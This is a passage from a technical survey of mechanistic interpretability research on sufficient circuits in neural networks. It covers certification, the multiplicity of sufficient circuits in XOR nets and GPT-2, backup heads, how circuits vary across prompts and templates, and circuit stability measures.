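On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, and on TaxiNet more than 90% did. Certified circuits had only one to three more units than sampled ones on average. The main drawback of certification was that it took longer than the sampling search, which took less than a second per circuit.

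The results for patching were similar. Depending on the dataset, 38–58% of the circuits found with zero ablation held when the replacement values could vary. For mean ablation, the range was 33–63%. Certified circuits were about the same size, and on MNIST they were smaller, averaging 17 neurons, compared with 20 for zero ablation and 19 for mean ablation. A CIFAR-10 circuit took about 90 minutes to certify.

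A certificate still applies only to its own context. The input certificates here assume zero ablation, and the patching certificates cover only the listed inputs. Both also depend on the size of the region, which Hadad and colleagues set to standard values from a verification competition. Other templates or distributions have to be tested separately.

The method has so far been applied only to small image networks. The largest certified circuits, in a CIFAR-10 network, averaged about 66 filters. Language models are harder because they are larger and because prompts consist of discrete tokens. A small region around one prompt's embeddings may contain no other prompt, so a useful certificate for a language task would have to cover a much larger region or a specified list of prompts.

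## Looking for other sets that are also sufficient

The tests in the previous section examine one set at a time, so a circuit can pass all of them even if other sets are also sufficient. Even in the three-variable example, you can't tell from a perfect score for {x1} that {x2, x3} is also sufficient. To rule out other sufficient sets, a researcher would have to try every other set, which is feasible only in very small networks.

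### Trying every circuit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every sufficient circuit in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained the network to compute XOR, then ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data.

They also interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and more than 45,000 in total.

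Both counts include near-duplicates. Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so a sufficient circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two. Some interpretations are also equivalent in practice. In one example, a neuron takes input from a NAND neuron and a NOR neuron, and the list includes it once as an OR gate and once as a copy of the NAND signal. These descriptions differ only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which cannot happen.

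The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000. The search skipped the densest circuits, yet no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 sufficient circuits in its last few layers. Each still works when joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 sufficient circuits. Choosing the smallest may not solve this, because Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

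### Telling equally accurate circuits apart

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* belongs to a 2026 series of LessWrong posts that looks for better ways to choose among sufficient sets. The experiments use an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several sets of neurons achieved perfect accuracy, and many of these sets did not contain one another, so the ambiguity came from more than adding unneeded neurons to a sufficient set.

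Two candidates stood out, and both followed the full network about equally well when the inputs were noisy or far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). The next step was to change the values of individual neurons. Changing a neuron in the circuit should have the same effect on the circuit and on the full network, while changing one outside the circuit should not affect the full network's output.

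| Neuron changed | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inside the circuit | normal | one candidate followed the full network slightly better |
| inside the circuit | extreme | most candidates passed |
| outside the circuit | normal | both candidates passed |
| outside the circuit | extreme | every candidate failed |

Only the first test helped choose between the two, and the margin was small. Extreme values inside the circuit were probably uninformative because the neurons' activation function flattens out, so different circuits respond almost identically. The failures in the last row are also hard to interpret, since the network may never produce such values itself.

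The ranking of candidates also depended on how the full network was trained. In a network trained without noise, one circuit was more robust to noisy inputs and another did better on inputs far from the training data. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treats the whole subcircuit as a single component, separate from the rest of the network.

### Searching for rivals in a language model

Nobody can try every circuit in GPT-2 small, but a search can look for one that differs from those already found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this by adding a fourth loss to DiscoGP, the method that learns which connections to keep while setting the others to zero. The new loss is

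(1/|E|) Σ σ(l),

where |E| is the number of connections in the whole graph, σ(l) is the probability that a mask keeps its connection, and the sum covers only the connections in earlier solutions. Reusing a connection therefore has a cost, and the search does so only if this helps enough with the other losses.

On the IOI task, the search found two sheaves, circuits that still work when everything else is set to zero. Sheaf A has 1,158 connections and sheaf B has 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, but they share only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, roughly half as many. On eight other tasks, pairs of sheaves had accuracies of 91% or more and overlaps of 5–11%.

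The researchers then ran the search 20 times for each task, with and without the penalty. The IOI results were:

| Search | Average connections | Average accuracy | Connections in all 20 | Connections in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| With the overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

Changing only the random starting point produced very different sheaves. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* takes the tiny intersections as evidence that the sheaves don't share a common core. But the intersection of many sets can only shrink as more sets are added, and 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no connection.

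With only the 11 shared connections, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. So with a tolerance of ten percentage points, all 20 sheaves contain the same small sufficient set, and none is close to minimal. The sheaves may differ in which connections raise their accuracy from 90% to nearly 100%, or in connections they don't need. Low overlap between large sets is therefore weak evidence that their minimal subsets differ.

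There is a theoretical reason to expect many sufficient sets. If each connection adds its own contribution to the output, the number of possible subsets grows much faster than the number of clearly different totals. Twenty contributions between 0 and 1 have more than a million subsets, but every total lies between 0 and 20. If that range is divided into steps of 0.001, each step contains the totals of about 52 subsets on average. When the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, differences this small don't change it.

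*All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses this idea to prove that several circuits with little overlap exist. The proof assumes the model behaves almost linearly, and it leaves out normalisation. Those assumptions are doubtful for a sheaf, because setting about 97% of the connections to zero takes the model far from its usual state.

### A circuit of three connections

The researchers searched the 11 shared connections for the smallest combination that still worked, and found three that produced the right name 86.7% of the time. These form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then from that head to the output.

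This head is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which make the name they attend to less likely. The chain supplies the head's value input but not its query or key, so the head cannot pick out a position and probably attends to all of them equally. The repeated name then contributes to the head's output twice and the other name once. Suppressing the names in that proportion would lower the repeated name's score more, leaving the right name more likely. If the chain works this way, it produces the right answer through a head that normally makes that answer less likely.

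*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that none of the three connections is necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing one connection already breaks the chain, so the second removal must disrupt something other than the chain's route to the answer.

The three connections are harder to replace as a group. When the researchers prevented the search from using any of them, it found no sheaf with an accuracy above 80% on the whole IOI task. The group therefore behaves like a blocking set, a set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient set.

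The search did find accurate sheaves without the three connections when it treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. But each of these tasks is easier than the original, because the answer is always in the same position. In prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John", it is the first of the two names, and in the other order it is the second. A sheaf could succeed on either task by outputting the name in that position, without detecting which name repeats, so these sheaves are not clear alternatives for the whole task.

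### When adding parts breaks a circuit

Removing sheaf A from the full model leaves 31,333 connections, including 1,193 of the 1,289 in sheaf B. Sheaf B alone always gives the right answer, so it is puzzling that this much larger set does so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

The other 30,140 connections may interfere with B, but the larger set also lacks the 96 connections that A and B share, and B may depend on those. The three-connection chain supports the second explanation. It is in all 20 sheaves from the repeated search, so A and B probably both contain it, and removing only those three connections from the full model lowers accuracy to 31%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether adding parts can destroy sufficiency.

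Tsui and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient circuit stays sufficient when components are added. They took circuits that had passed a sufficiency test in two Qwen3 language models, added random components without removing any, and repeated the test. In Qwen3-1.7B, 83% of the enlarged circuits failed, and in Qwen3-8B, 56% did. Many of the failures in the larger model were close to the threshold, but in the smaller model the circuits generally got worse as more components were added.

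This is strong evidence that sufficiency isn't monotone in these models, at least under this test. It also means that a failed circuit may contain a sufficient one. When Tsui and colleagues searched inside the enlarged circuits that had failed, they found a sufficient circuit in about 70% of them. About half of the sufficient circuits they found were the original circuit, and the rest were different.

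### Whether the search creates what it finds

A more basic objection is that the rival circuits may not be mechanisms the model uses. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that a search that replaces removed parts with zeros or averages may learn a new solution to the task. It compares this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large enough network with random weights already contains a smaller network that can do a given task. Finding that smaller network is a form of training, even though no weights change.

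Earlier results make this a serious concern. Conmy and colleagues' mask search improved its score on a network that lacked the relevant ability, and Drori's search assembled a circuit for a nonsense task. The three-connection chain may be another example, because it seems to use a head for the opposite of its usual purpose.

Gao and colleagues provide further evidence of how much freedom these searches have. At every level of task loss, their learned masks gave much smaller circuits than choosing units by attribution scores did. This could be because the search is better, but the resulting circuits often had poorly calibrated outputs, so they fitted a new scale and offset to each circuit's logits. The circuit's raw output therefore reproduced the behaviour less closely than the reported loss suggests.

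The remedy in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* is to give removed parts their values from a corrupted prompt. These values carry information that points to a wrong answer, so the circuit has to overcome it. Results from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggest that this helps but doesn't produce a unique circuit:

| Method | Condition | Average connections | Connections in every run |
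|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | removed parts set to zero | 2,195 | 302 |
| ACDC | removed parts take corrupted values | 353 | 174 |
| Edge Pruning | must choose the right name | 320 | 35 |
| Edge Pruning | must match the full output distribution | 499 | 226 |

The ACDC runs differed only in the order they tested the heads within each layer. When removed parts had their values replaced with corrupted ones, about half of the average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 14% when the values were replaced with zeros. ACDC doesn't train a mask, so mask training cannot explain all the variation. In Edge Pruning, requiring circuits to match the model's whole output allowed fewer alternatives than requiring them to choose the right name. A stricter definition of the behaviour therefore seems at least as useful as a better replacement rule.

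If accuracy drops when a circuit is removed, that is some evidence that the model depends on the circuit. Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 ACDC circuits from the full model. Accuracy on the copying task fell to 0% for 69 of them and was at most 0.44% for the other six. Each circuit must therefore contain something necessary for the task, which would be hard to explain if the search had merely assembled it from unrelated parts. But a circuit may also contain connections that play no part in the behaviour, and other sufficient circuits may share its essential parts.

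A useful control is to run the same search on the same architecture with random weights. If the random network needs far more connections to reach the same accuracy, the circuit's accuracy must come largely from the trained weights. Showing that the trained model normally uses those connections together would still require comparing the activity inside the circuit with activity in the full model, as Drori did.

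### Learning a whole family of sets

Another drawback of penalising overlap is that minimal sets can legitimately share units. In the server example, one disk belongs to two minimal causes of failure, and a search that discourages reuse might miss one of them. Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning, which Tsui and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this by rewarding each set for what it adds to the others.

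A program called a policy learns to propose sets, several at a time. A verifier accepts or rejects each one. If sufficiency is monotone, accepting a set also certifies every set that contains it. The method then rewards each accepted set for the sets that only it certifies.

To calculate the reward, imagine drawing a random set that includes each unit with probability 0.7. A proposal's reward is the probability that the random set contains that proposal and no other accepted one. Suppose the policy proposes three sets for x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1):

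| Proposed set | Sets that only it certifies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | {x1} and {x1, x3} | 0.21 |
| {x2, x3} | {x2, x3} | 0.147 |
| {x1, x2} | none | 0 |

The set {x1, x2} receives no reward because {x1} already certifies everything that it does. If the policy stops proposing {x1, x2}, the reward for {x1} rises to 0.357. The two minimal sets, {x1} and {x2, x3}, both receive a reward despite their different sizes. A reward for success alone would treat all three proposals equally, and adding a penalty for size would favour {x1} over {x2, x3}. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward that scores each proposal separately can solve this problem in general.

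The first test of the method used logical formulas with 14 variables, whose minimal sets could be listed. Sufficiency is monotone for these formulas, which makes them a favourable case. Each had about 18 minimal sets on average, and the method found 12.1 of them, or about two thirds, compared with 1.3 for a standard method with a size penalty and 4.3 for the best alternatives. About three quarters of the proposals it accepted were minimal.

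They then applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 attention heads and MLP blocks. The behaviour was answering multiple-choice questions on a given subject, and they replaced the values of removed components with values from another prompt for the same task. A circuit passed if its KL divergence from the full model was less than a fifth of the divergence with every component replaced. The method found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject. The table describes the families for three subjects.

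| Circuits found | Median size | Components in at least one | Components in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

The circuits in each family share a small core, but most of their components differ. They are better evidence of real alternatives than the large IOI sheaves, because removing any single component from one of these circuits makes it fail the test. This makes them locally minimal, though not necessarily subset-minimal.

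The reward assumes that adding components to a sufficient circuit keeps it sufficient, but in this model most of the enlarged circuits failed. Accepting a circuit therefore doesn't guarantee that larger circuits containing it are sufficient, though the method can still discourage redundant proposals. The circuits in these families were also much less faithful on new questions, where they removed only 38% of the divergence caused by replacing every component. The test on the original prompts required at least 80%, so some of the variety among the circuits may come from fitting a particular set of prompts. This weakness isn't specific to the new method, since a single ACDC circuit did only slightly better on the new questions, at 42%.

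### Parts that matter only when others are missing

Some alternatives are hard to find because they do almost nothing until another part fails. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-known case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three main name movers reduced the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight backups roughly tripled their combined contribution. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

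A component's measured importance therefore depends on which parts have already been removed (the conditioning set). In the three-variable function at (1, 1, 1), setting x1 to 0 has no effect while x2 and x3 are 1, but it changes the output once x2 is 0. A fourth variable that the function ignores would have no effect in either case. Measurements on the unaltered function cannot distinguish x1 from the ignored variable, and Gong and colleagues prove that the same can happen with a perfectly dormant backup in a network.

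Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each component twice:

1. Remove the component from the full model and record how much the output changes.
2. Remove a chosen primary set, such as the three name movers, and record the new output.
3. Remove the component as well and record how much the output changes this time.
4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the components by the result.

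The change in output is a squared difference in logits, weighted by the full model's token probabilities. Components that are equally important in both situations score zero, so the highest-ranked components are those that become more important. Removing the whole primary set at once also reveals backups that respond only when several of its members are missing, which testing pairs could miss.

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation could find the eight known backups among the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best method that used only the unaltered model scored 0.665, and the best that measured importance only after removing the name movers scored 0.767. An attribution method that also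 compared the model before and after the removal scored 0.938, so making this comparison matters more than exactly how the effects are measured.

Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave an average score of only 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much their removal damages the model. Changes in normalisation don't explain it either, because holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the score to 0.983.

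Gong and colleagues tested whether these heads compensate for the loss by removing the name movers and holding other heads at the outputs they had in the unaltered model. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. Some highly ranked heads outside the known eight probably compensate too.

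They also added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. Before the addition, removing the name movers changed the logit differences of this circuit and the full model by amounts that were 0.47 apart. Adding the top eight reduced this gap to 0.24, below the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit. Ranking heads only by their importance after the removal reduced it to 0.18, but removing those heads disrupted unrelated text much more. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the added heads are specific backups.

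The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated sequences worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. The method needs a primary set to start from, so it can find backups for a known circuit but not an unrelated, unknown circuit.

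Backups also make the rival sheaves harder to interpret. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that these are active alternatives, already at work in the normal model. But the main test sets everything outside a sheaf to zero, which could make a component important even if it is idle in the full model. Measuring the effect of B's own connections in the full model, and again after removing A's, would help show whether B is an active alternative or a backup.

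## Measuring how much the set changes when the prompts change

When a second search returns a different circuit, the cause may be the prompts, not a rival or a backup. Three kinds of change are worth separating:

- A new sample comes from the same distribution, so only details such as the names, places and objects differ.
- A rewording expresses the same content differently, for example with "handed a drink to" in place of "gave a drink to".
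- A new template changes the sentence pattern. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might become "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The overlap between circuits from two samples is the baseline for judging the effect of changing the wording or template. If two samples from one template give circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.6, an index of 0.6 between circuits from two templates is no evidence that the model treats the templates differently.

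### New samples and rewordings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* applied EAP-IG to IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. EAP-IG scores connections by averaging gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The researchers changed the prompts by bootstrapping (drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement, so that some repeat and others drop out), by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing.

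The agreement task has no paraphrased prompts, so the overall averages cover different tasks. The last two columns of the table use only the five combinations of model and task with results for all three changes. "Disagreement" is how often the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Change | Average overlap, all results | Average overlap, same five | Disagreement, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
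| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than fresh datasets did. On IOI, however, circuits from bootstrap samples in the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on 66–69% of prompts, compared with 15–22% for circuits from fresh datasets. This gap is surprising because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. The study used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for this task, so the two conditions may have differed in more than the sampling.

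The circuits were also very small. The search started with the 30 highest-scoring connections and added more only until a path joined the input to the output. In one comparison of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. At that size, a single connection has a large effect on the index. Two circuits of seven connections that share six of them score 6/8, or 0.75.

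Many of these circuits were not sufficient either. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts, even with fresh datasets. Their overlap of roughly 0.8 measures how repeatable the search is, but it is weak evidence about how much sufficient sets vary.

GPT-2 small gave more stable and more accurate circuits. For subject–verb agreement, the search returned the same circuit every time, though every prompt was just "The" and a noun. Across tasks, the distribution of overlaps had several peaks, which suggests that the search returns one of a few distinct circuits depending on the sample.

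Some of the variation comes from the model and some from the scoring method. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers compared the exact effect of ablating each connection with the estimate from plain EAP. Both varied widely from prompt to prompt, but EAP's estimates varied more relative to their average. The set would therefore still depend somewhat on which prompts were sampled, even if the effects were measured exactly.

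The researchers collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small by varying the prompts and the search settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, and only seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### A score that depends less on the sample

CEAP, the alternative to EAP-IG that Wu and colleagues introduced, reduces the part of the variation that comes from scoring. Let a₀, a₁, …, a_K be the values of an activation as the input moves in K equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and let gₖ be the gradient of the metric at step k. For each activation, the scores are

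EAP-IG: Σ gₖ × (a_K − a₀)/K

CEAP: Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. A connection's score adds up the scores of the activations it carries. The two methods need the same gradients, so they cost about the same, and they differ only in how they weight them.

The difference can reverse a ranking. This example, with three steps, follows the one that Wu and colleagues use in their proof:

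| Connection | Activation at each step | Gradients | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1/3, 4/3, 5/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of A's movement happens in the middle step, where it has no effect on the metric, but EAP-IG still counts that movement and ranks A above B. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying score always gives the right order when the output is a sum of separate branches, because each score then equals the exact effect of its branch. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole transformer, because although the residual stream is a sum of this kind, the later layers that take it as input are not.

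Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample and measured the overlap between circuits for all six pairs. They kept the templates separate, so that only the sample changed. The overlap was higher for CEAP than for EAP-IG, or about the same. They report these results as curves across templates and circuit sizes, not as a single average gain.

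A method could achieve perfect overlap by returning the same connections for every task, so the comparison also included faithfulness. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, with no consistent advantage. Both methods score a connection along the path that activations take in the intact model, but activations follow a different path once the other connections carry corrupted values. CEAP is therefore a better choice for finding a repeatable circuit, but it hasn't been shown to find a more sufficient one.

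### Circuits that follow the template

Better scoring doesn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, written in many templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They generally chose a circuit size that kept the average faithfulness error below 0.2. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing between groups.

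The paper gives details of two circuits, each for a single prompt. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 connections, and the circuit for a prompt that starts "The teachers the parent" has 754. Their Jaccard index is 0.126, which means that they share 164 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 17.

These prompts may need different circuits because the model has to carry the grammatical number of "senators" across six words in the first, whereas the verb in the second agrees with the last word of the prompt. Wu and colleagues regard a task as a set of prompts that a person could answer with one procedure. Making the verb agree with the subject is one such procedure, but a person following it would still have to find the subject in a different place in each prompt.

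The differences are sometimes less sharp. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed a continuum instead of separate groups. For IOI, even circuits with 6,000 connections, nearly a fifth of the graph, had an average error above 0.2. Sets that large overlap more by chance, so the index is less informative for them.

### Whether sparse training merges the circuits

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained have smaller circuits than dense models, possibly because a sparse model has so few connections that it must use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on two Python tasks, closing a string with a single or double quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of its model's connections. The table gives the average overlap between circuits for prompts from different templates.

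| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Dense, closest in test loss to the 3.7 million model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer weights had more overlap. But the dense model had more overlap than the comparable sparse one on quotation marks, and nearly identical overlap on the other task. Making the activations sparse as well lowered the overlap further, to 0.213 for quotation marks in the most extreme case.

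A less encouraging explanation for the rise in overlap among the sparse models is that a model with few weights may have to use each one for several purposes. As the number of weights fell, overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by about as much as overlap between circuits for different quotation-mark templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that sparsity doesn't solve the problem, but they leave open how much of the overlap reflects a shared procedure.

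### Tracing one circuit per prompt

If circuits depend on the template, averaging over many templates may produce a circuit that the model never uses as a whole. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by using ACC++, which traces a circuit for one prompt from a single forward pass, without a corrupted prompt or patching.

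ACC++ starts from the way an attention head chooses where to look. Before normalisation, the head's score for attending from position d to position s is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s).

Here x_d and x_s are the contents of the residual stream at the two positions, and Ω is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ. The residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so one can calculate how much each component contributed along each direction. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal. The method then works backwards:

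1. Start with the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, estimate how much every signal contributed to its attention.
3. Remove the strongest signals one by one, recalculating the head's attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. These signals become connections in the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent the signals.

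The circuits are compact, averaging 154 connections for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for the method's predecessor. However, ACC++ identifies what each head needed to attend where it did, which is closer to necessity than to sufficiency. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. Its circuits show which routes the model used on a prompt, but they are not sufficient sets in the sense of the four-part claim.

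Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed more groups, each small, that followed the wording. A researcher trying to expose different circuits would therefore need to vary the name order in GPT-2 small but the wording in Pythia-160M.

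Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, appears in both groups of the split in GPT-2 small. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that ACC++ labels "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt. These signals cause the name mover to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, that cue would point to the wrong person, and the name mover instead relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

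A language model wrote these labels, so they are suggestive at best. In a sample of IOI signals, 63% of the labels in GPT-2 small fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than they fitted random text, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. But the grouping of the circuits doesn't depend on the labels, and a different kind of analysis found a similar split. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for IOI as a whole when results were averaged over all prompts, but was involved only when the right name came second.

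### The same heads in different languages

The measured similarity of two circuits also depends on what the comparison includes. Franco and colleagues translated the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components across languages, as earlier work had found, but the signals between those components were often specific to a language. An index that counts only heads would therefore show more overlap than one that also counts signals.

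With signals included, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how far apart the languages are in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88), and the results for Gemma 2 2B were similar. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of those compare English with a Romance language, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between English and the other three.

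### Stability as a sign of generalisation

A model that has learned a general procedure might be expected to use the same circuit throughout a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. Instead of choosing which connections to keep, Sun gives each connection e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)],

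where L is the performance metric. The full list of scores is a "soft circuit". To compare two subtasks, s and s′, Sun calculates the rank correlation K between their lists, which is 1 when both put the connections in the same order. A model is ε-circuit stable if

average of K(c_s, c_s′) > ε

for every chosen way of dividing the task into subtasks, where s and s′ are drawn at random in proportion to how common they are. Two particular soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α.

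Rank correlation avoids an arbitrary cut-off for circuit size, but it gives equal weight to every connection, including the tens of thousands that hardly matter. Two subtasks could rely on the same few hundred connections and still have a low correlation because the rest are ranked differently.

The main experiment used addition in Gemma 2 2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At α = 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families:

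- both operands have the same number of digits;
- their lengths differ by one digit;
- the first operand is longer;
- the second operand is longer;
- the second operand has a single digit.

At α = 0.4 there was only one family, and most splits appeared between 0.58 and 0.79, so the number of families depends heavily on the threshold.

The families corresponded to differences in the model's accuracy. Swapping the operands doesn't change a sum, but the model was usually more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but dropped steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one.

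A second experiment tested whether phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses the same circuit for Boolean expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses do not change the answer when an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, but the model still used significantly different soft circuits, and adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40%. When expressions also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a competent model should respond to them. The circuits differed here too, but the model maintained its accuracy.

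Sun concludes that more stability isn't always better, and that how to interpret it depends on whether the subtasks should share a procedure. This is reasonable, but it makes stability less useful as a predictor. The circuits changed both when the model failed and when it succeeded, so a researcher would need to know the task's structure to tell which outcome a change predicts.

In the third experiment, Sun asked two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether statements about sport were plausible. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. Sun divided the questions into subtasks at random, so the subtasks all came from the same distribution. As Sun acknowledges, the result is closer to a measure of sampling variance than of change between subtasks. The step-by-step prompts probably also had longer worked examples, and this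 extra shared text could have made the circuits more alike.

All three experiments compare circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks. They show that the two are related, but a stronger test would use circuit stability on some subtasks to predict accuracy on others before measuring it.

### Whether a task has a circuit at all

Because circuits differ between templates, Franco and colleagues analyse each prompt separately. They then group prompts with similar circuits into families and describe each family by a representative circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in the family. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gives two representative circuits instead of one.

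Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. People can express a task in endlessly many templates, and an untested template may use a circuit that nobody has found. They therefore argue that a complete task circuit may be unattainable, and that changing a known circuit may not reliably control the model's behaviour. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the stronger claim that finding a complete circuit is impossible.

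The stronger wording goes beyond the evidence. An unlimited number of templates need not produce an unlimited number of circuits, because many templates could share one. About 30 templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small produced only two clear groups, and 30 combinations of wording and name order for IOI also produced two. The finer groups in Pythia-160M support Wu and colleagues better. The full model is also a complete circuit for any task, so the dispute is over whether a small complete circuit exists and how anyone would know that it was complete.

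Prompt families don't settle that either, because someone has to trace a new template before knowing which family it belongs to. Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make it easier to say what a circuit explains, but it would make the claim that each task has one circuit true by definition. A more informative test would be to keep adding templates and count how often one starts a new family. If new families became rare, a finite collection of circuits could cover most of the task, though this wouldn't prove that it covered everything.

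## Testing whether a set found in one context is sufficient in another

Overlap measures whether two searches returned the same units, but not whether either set can do the other's job. A transfer table tests that directly. Find a set in each context, run every set in every context, and arrange the results with one row per set and one column per context. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), which outputs 1 at all three of these inputs, the table looks like this when the variables outside the set may take any values:

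| Set | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | sufficient | not sufficient | sufficient |
| {x2, x3} | sufficient | sufficient | not sufficient |

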